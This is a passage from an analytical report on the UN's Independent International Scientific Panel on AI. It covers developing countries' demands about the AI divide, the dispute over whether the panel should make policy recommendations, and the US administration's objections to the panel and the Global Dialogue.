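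Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, asserted each state's sovereign right to make its own AI policy and wanted ethical frameworks to take account of the "national and societal values of each state". This language allows for cultural differences, but a government could also use it to resist outside scrutiny of surveillance or censorship. The UAE Mission to the UN (2026) endorsed both the Arab Group's statement and the bloc's, and its delegate then asked about people with disabilities, humanitarian work, and data centres' use of water and energy.

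The Caribbean Community's 14 members had more local concerns. Saint Kitts and Nevis described plans for AI to support early disaster warnings, drones to assess storm damage, and a regional data-sharing hub. The group welcomed the panel but made no specific requests of it. Uganda, which asked for more than most, said that the Global South must stop being a mere source of raw data and wanted the panel to investigate ways of sharing the profits.

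Russia, which is outside the bloc, similarly asked the panel to focus on the interests of the "global majority" and on overcoming digital inequality.

### Whether the panel should recommend policy

States disagreed most sharply over recommendations. Uruguay, speaking for the bloc, asked what concrete recommendations the panel was considering on access to technology, and whether the July report would include "actionable" ones for developing countries. India, which had just endorsed Uruguay's statement, warned the panel against becoming a forum for "political negotiation or policy prescription".

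Bengio answered that the panel makes no recommendations. If it did, he said, it would quickly become politicised and find it harder to stick to the evidence. Governments could bring their own values and choices to the Global Dialogue. Ressa agreed that policy was the governments' job, although in the automatic transcript she then says that the panel recommends and governments implement.

Switzerland supported Bengio's position, saying that the panel's role was not to draft political recommendations. But nearly an hour after Bengio had ruled out recommendations, China's delegate hoped that the report's recommendations would be "practical, effective, and actionable". Kenya and the Philippines then asked for recommendations too. The delegates were probably reading from prepared texts, but those texts show what their governments had expected.

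In February 2025, the Group of 77 expected the Global Dialogue to produce policy recommendations and the panel to report on capabilities, risks and "policy gaps". By September, it was describing the panel as a source of "impartial and evidence-based advice", a larger role than assessment.

There is a good argument for policy advice, since a ministry with two officials working on AI may not know how to use a scientific assessment that a ministry with a large technical staff could turn into policy. But policy also depends on how a country weighs growth against safety, or privacy against better public services, and 40 scientists have no mandate to decide that for it. Recommendations would also give governments and companies a stronger reason to pressure the panel. Bengio's position therefore seems right, as long as the panel still compares what different policies have achieved. The resolution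 allows such comparisons, and they would meet much of the practical need behind the bloc's request.

The preliminary report's section on the AI divide lists possible responses, such as regional AI residencies, joint doctoral programmes, credits for computing time, national safety institutes and technical secondments for regulators. The panel also says that a Global Fund on AI, proposed by Guterres, "may help". It does not tell any government to adopt these measures, but a reader could easily take the list as advice.

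### What the report and the Geneva meeting delivered

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described the AI divide mostly as the developing countries wanted. It wrote that the divide concerns the capacity to influence AI as well as access to it, and that this capacity depends on infrastructure, talent and competent public institutions. It cited UN figures showing that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

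The report also contains evidence on problems that research in rich countries can miss. AI models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards may not fit local habits. In East Africa, for example, a scam might use mobile money and a local language. The panel also included successes, as India had asked. AI helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening worked because an existing care network made sure patients received treatment afterwards.

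The panel acknowledged the shortage of evidence from poorer countries but could not fix it. It added that economic research focuses more on large firms and formal jobs. Many people in developing countries work outside both, so findings about productivity or employment may not apply to them. The section on the divide discusses investment, talent and open models but does not mention patents or technology transfer, although the bloc had asked about both.

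In Geneva the Group of 77 said the report confirmed many of its concerns "through scientific evidence". It proposed that the panel provide evidence, governments provide political direction through the Global Dialogue, and the UN system turn both into practical support. This is close to the division of labour the bloc had favoured in February 2025. The group did not repeat its request for recommendations from the panel. It asked for capacity building to become a "permanent pillar" of international cooperation, with support for universities, regulators and research centres as well as training courses.

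The Geneva meeting was well attended. In April, the Group of 77 had asked for travel support so that representatives of developing countries could take part. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, while the EU's figure is over 170. Some participants in the Brookings discussion called the meeting the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the debate abstract.

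Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first in the more than 1,500 written submissions received before the meeting, while most other groups put safety first. The bloc's priority therefore has strong support among the states that will vote on the panel's future, but less among the companies, researchers and civil society groups whose money and expertise capacity building would need.

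The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue, El Salvador and Estonia, listed the divide among four areas of emerging agreement. They called sustained investment and access to relevant technologies "essential", according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, UN ODET's abstract of their summary. This wording is welcome to the bloc but does not specify who should pay. CADE also describes calls for more spending on computing power, data and skills but mentions no pledges.

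Developing countries may have to build some of this capacity together. The panel suggested that AI development has become so expensive that coalitions of countries may need to pool data, capital, computing power and talent. Chatham House makes a similar proposal and points to Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Pooling would reduce dependence on the United States and China, but even a broad coalition would start far behind, because only a tenth of the computing power in the largest clusters is outside those two countries.

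## The United States' objection

The United States leads the world in AI, and its government is the panel's main opponent. Other governments have argued over how the panel should work, but the Trump administration says the UN should not be doing this work at all. In much of its case, the administration misdescribes the panel, which cannot regulate anything. Its objections to where the UN process could lead and to how the UN chose the panel's 40 members are stronger.

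### From sponsor to opponent

In March 2024, US diplomats under President Joe Biden drafted the General Assembly's resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored. The diplomats did not want the resolution to lead to new UN bodies. A month later, the US sent other governments a confidential paper that called proposals for new panels, funds or mechanisms "premature", according to *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024).

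The paper argued that existing agencies could do the work. For example, the Food and Agriculture Organization could study AI and food security, and the World Meteorological Organization AI and weather forecasting. American officials also doubted that a scientific panel could reach consensus on technical questions. So far that doubt seems too pessimistic, since the panel's members agreed on a preliminary report, although it was smoothly worded. The concern about duplicating agencies' work has held up better, and the UK raised it again in June 2026.

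American doubts about new UN bodies for AI predate the second Trump administration. Biden was still president when member states agreed to create the panel in September 2024. But his officials accepted that the UN had a role in building consensus on AI, while Trump's reject international governance of AI in principle. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes earlier steps which show that this is also a break with Trump's first term.

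| Date | President | American position |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Trump | Endorses the OECD's AI principles and welcomes the G20's |
| 2020 | Trump | Helps found the Global Partnership on AI |
| 2023 | Biden | Backs the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety |
| 2024 | Biden | Leads the General Assembly resolution and backs the Council of Europe's AI treaty |
| February 2025 | Trump | Declines to sign the Paris summit declaration |
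| September 2025 | Trump | Rejects global governance of AI at the Security Council |
| February 2026 | Trump | Votes against the panel's members |

In July 2025, while negotiations on the panel were still under way, the administration published its AI Action Plan. In the plan, it supports cooperation among like-minded countries. But it objects that many international efforts have promoted heavy regulation or cultural agendas at odds with American values, or have let Chinese companies influence standards for surveillance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

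### August and September 2025

Little is publicly known about what American delegates asked for in the negotiations. The United Nations summary of the meeting on 26 August, when the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, quotes Iraq and Denmark on the AI text but not the United States. The summary does not list every speaker, so an American delegate may also have spoken.

The United States gave reasons for requesting a recorded vote on another text that morning, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics. The US delegate said that such cooperation duplicated the UN's own efforts and distracted it from its core mission of peace and security. Six months later, the US made a similar argument about core missions against the panel.

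*The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), published by Spain's Foreign Ministry, took the adoption by consensus as a sign of "broad support from the international community". That fairly described most governments' views, but American silence did not necessarily mean support, since the US could equally have expected to lose a vote or thought the text harmless. The later no vote therefore does not contradict any recorded American endorsement.

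On 24 September, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the Security Council that the US rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). Guterres had opened the meeting by urging governments to nominate experts for the panel, and Bengio, who was not yet its co-chair, had warned that humans could lose control of advanced AI. Kratsios called "so-called existential risk" an ideological fixation but did not mention the panel, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The next day, the US stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue, though Microsoft and Meta took part.

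Other American statements from that period are harder to reconcile. The State Department told reporters that it would "vigorously advocate" in international bodies for approaches to AI governance that reflect American values, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. That position implies taking part in such bodies. Trump said he hoped the UN could play "a constructive role", but he was talking about one early AI project. In the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security, the United States took Kratsios's harder line and called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive".

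### Overreach and sovereignty

The February vote came a month after the administration ordered withdrawals from a number of UN organisations. The panel has no member states, and its two American experts serve as individuals, so the administration could not withdraw from it and could only vote against the list of members.

Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US Mission to the UN, called both the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and told the Assembly that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. She also objected to the panel's establishment "as currently constituted", according to the United Nations. That wording could mean that the US would accept a different panel, but changing the membership would not address her objection to the UN's role. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian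 assistance instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

The US objection misdescribes the panel, which has no regulatory powers. The UN already had scientific bodies on climate change and atomic radiation. The US itself brought AI to the General Assembly in 2024, which makes it hard to argue that AI is outside the UN's competence. Lovelace's list of core missions also omits economic and social development, which is in the UN Charter and is the main reason many developing countries want the panel.

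The objection is stronger when it concerns what the panel's reports could lead to. According to Oweke in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, the reports feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact through the Global Dialogue, and governments could use that review to start work on an international legal instrument on AI or to end the UN's AI work altogether.

Lovelace was right that the panel belongs to a larger political project, because some of the panel's supporters want rules for AI. Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that the world must build "coherent global regulatory frameworks". Spain, also speaking for Costa Rica, said after the February vote that AI required governance frameworks that no state could build alone.

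That project is a long way from producing binding rules. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the ITU, said in Geneva that such rules were essentially unachievable in the current political climate (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). A treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, so the US could stay out. American companies would still be somewhat affected if other governments cited the panel's findings when regulating their own markets, but those governments would be exercising the same national sovereignty that Lovelace was defending.

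### Authoritarian influence

Lovelace also said that the US would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and accused such regimes of wanting "controlled surveillance societies", according to the Associated Press. The panel does not ask governments to cede authority, so the remaining concern is that authoritarian states could sway its findings.

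The panel's membership gives them little direct means of doing so. China and the United States have two experts each. The list in IISD (2026) also includes one from Russia and one from Iran, as well as experts from France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Poland and South Korea. Governments cannot edit the panel's reports. American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, and Israel, Australia, Canada and South Korea joined the EU's statement welcoming the panel. If they shared the American concern, they did not think it was reason enough to oppose the panel.

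An expert whose job depends on an authoritarian government may still hesitate to criticise it, even when serving in a personal capacity. Ukraine supported the panel but raised a specific concern of this kind about the Russian member. Lovelace made a more general argument and named no member, according to reports by the UN and the Associated Press.

The evidence of Chinese influence is better elsewhere in the UN system. At the ITU, which helped review candidates for the panel, the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads a push to develop tests for AI models. A new ITU group on embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines) also has Chinese leadership. Stokel-Walker argues that this matters because whoever writes the tests helps decide what counts as safe. These roles do not show that China influenced the choice of panel members or their report.

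It also raises doubts about the American remedy. Arnaud Taddei, a strategist at the American company Broadcom who chairs an ITU group on cybersecurity standards, complained in Geneva that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while their Chinese counterparts have planned and organised. If influence goes to the countries that take part, the United States gives China more of it by staying away. CSIS notes that the Action Plan calls for countering Chinese influence in international bodies, but that Kratsios's approach is to reduce the role of those bodies. That could work if other countries also lost interest in them, but the February vote gives little reason to expect that.

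### How the UN chose the members

The most specific US objection is about transparency. Lovelace said the administration was concerned about "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel.

The UN did disclose much about the process, including the general criteria and the names of the three bodies that reviewed the candidates. At the February meeting, Mexico praised the "profound sense of reflection and diligence" behind the selection. The Group of 77, which had always wanted a transparent and merit-based process, welcomed the list.

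General criteria do not explain why one qualified candidate won a seat and another did not. The UN's summary of the vote and the Associated Press report do not mention scores, a shortlist or reasons for individual choices. Outsiders can check the list for balance, but neither the list nor praise from governments that liked the result shows how the reviewers weighed balance against expertise, or how much government nominations counted.

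Lovelace's complaint is therefore reasonable, though it does not show that the UN chose badly or favoured anyone. The UN could address it without abolishing the panel. Before the next selection, it could publish its scoring method and a short justification for each person it proposes, while keeping unsuccessful candidates' names private.

### Innovation and the American alternative

Days after the vote, Kratsios set out the economic argument at an AI summit in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he cited the Global Dialogue as an example of forums that maintain "a general atmosphere of fear", although its first full session was more than four months away. He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He gave nuclear power as a warning, saying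 its promise had gone unrealised for decades.

Excessive caution does have drawbacks, and India has also warned the panel against concentrating only on risk. But the panel's mandate covers both opportunities and risks, and the panel had published nothing when Kratsios spoke. Its later warning that safeguards are falling behind could encourage regulation. Whether that would hold back useful innovation depends on the rules, which governments would still have to write.

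Kratsios also said a lack of public trust was limiting AI adoption in the United States. The UK had made a similar point in the February debate. Independent assessments could help build that trust.

The American government also wants evidence about dangerous capabilities. In June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release, according to Tanner and colleagues. A month earlier, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The administration therefore accepts that governments may need to examine AI systems for risks, but wants to do so nationally. National testing can protect secrets that a UN panel could not handle, but it does little for countries that have no testing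 agency and no leverage over American companies.

Kratsios offered such countries American technology. The American AI Exports Program would help partners buy chips, data centres and models that they could run within their own borders. He said developing countries face two extra barriers, a lack of finance and a lack of technical skills, much as the Group of 77 does. New programmes at several American agencies and a new World Bank fund would help with finance. A "Tech Prosperity Corps" within the Peace Corps would help with skills by sending technical volunteers.

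The American offer could deliver practical help sooner than a scientific report. But it ties that help to buying American products, and the bloc wants to depend less on foreign technology. Kratsios answered that no country can realistically build everything itself and that partners would own the infrastructure they bought.

The administration also has its own group of like-minded states, Pax Silica. At the group's June 2026 summit, the US and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. Ten new partners joined the group, including the EU, Costa Rica and El Salvador. Costa Rica had helped lead the negotiations that created the panel, and El Salvador was co-chairing the Global Dialogue. These governments evidently see no need to choose between Pax Silica and the UN.

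The American alternative also carries political risk. Participants in the Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said that many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance about access to advanced American models after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Several also questioned what the group had to offer without a public plan.

### A limited return in Geneva

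By the summer of 2026, American officials were leaving some room for cooperation. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in June that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He added that the White House was discussing coordination with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, but had not decided how to proceed, Nextgov reported. The panel's reports also cover cyberattacks and deepfakes, so the disagreement is partly about who should assess these problems.

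No American delegate spoke in the final 50 minutes of the co-chairs' briefing to the Assembly on 19 June, according to the United Nations transcript. Neither co-chair mentioned an American question in their closing answers.

The US took part in the Global Dialogue in July, after skipping its launch ten months earlier. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, whose speech promoted AI adoption and economic growth. According to Richardson's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (2026), Strickland said that companies often understand AI development better than governments do and should help shape standards. Morocco had treated the same gap in knowledge as a reason to welcome the panel.

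Not all American companies share the administration's view of the UN. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the same meeting that the UN, the ITU and UNESCO had essential roles in governing AI. Neither Richardson nor Tanner and colleagues report that Strickland mentioned the panel, so American attendance in Geneva is not evidence that the administration has dropped its objection.
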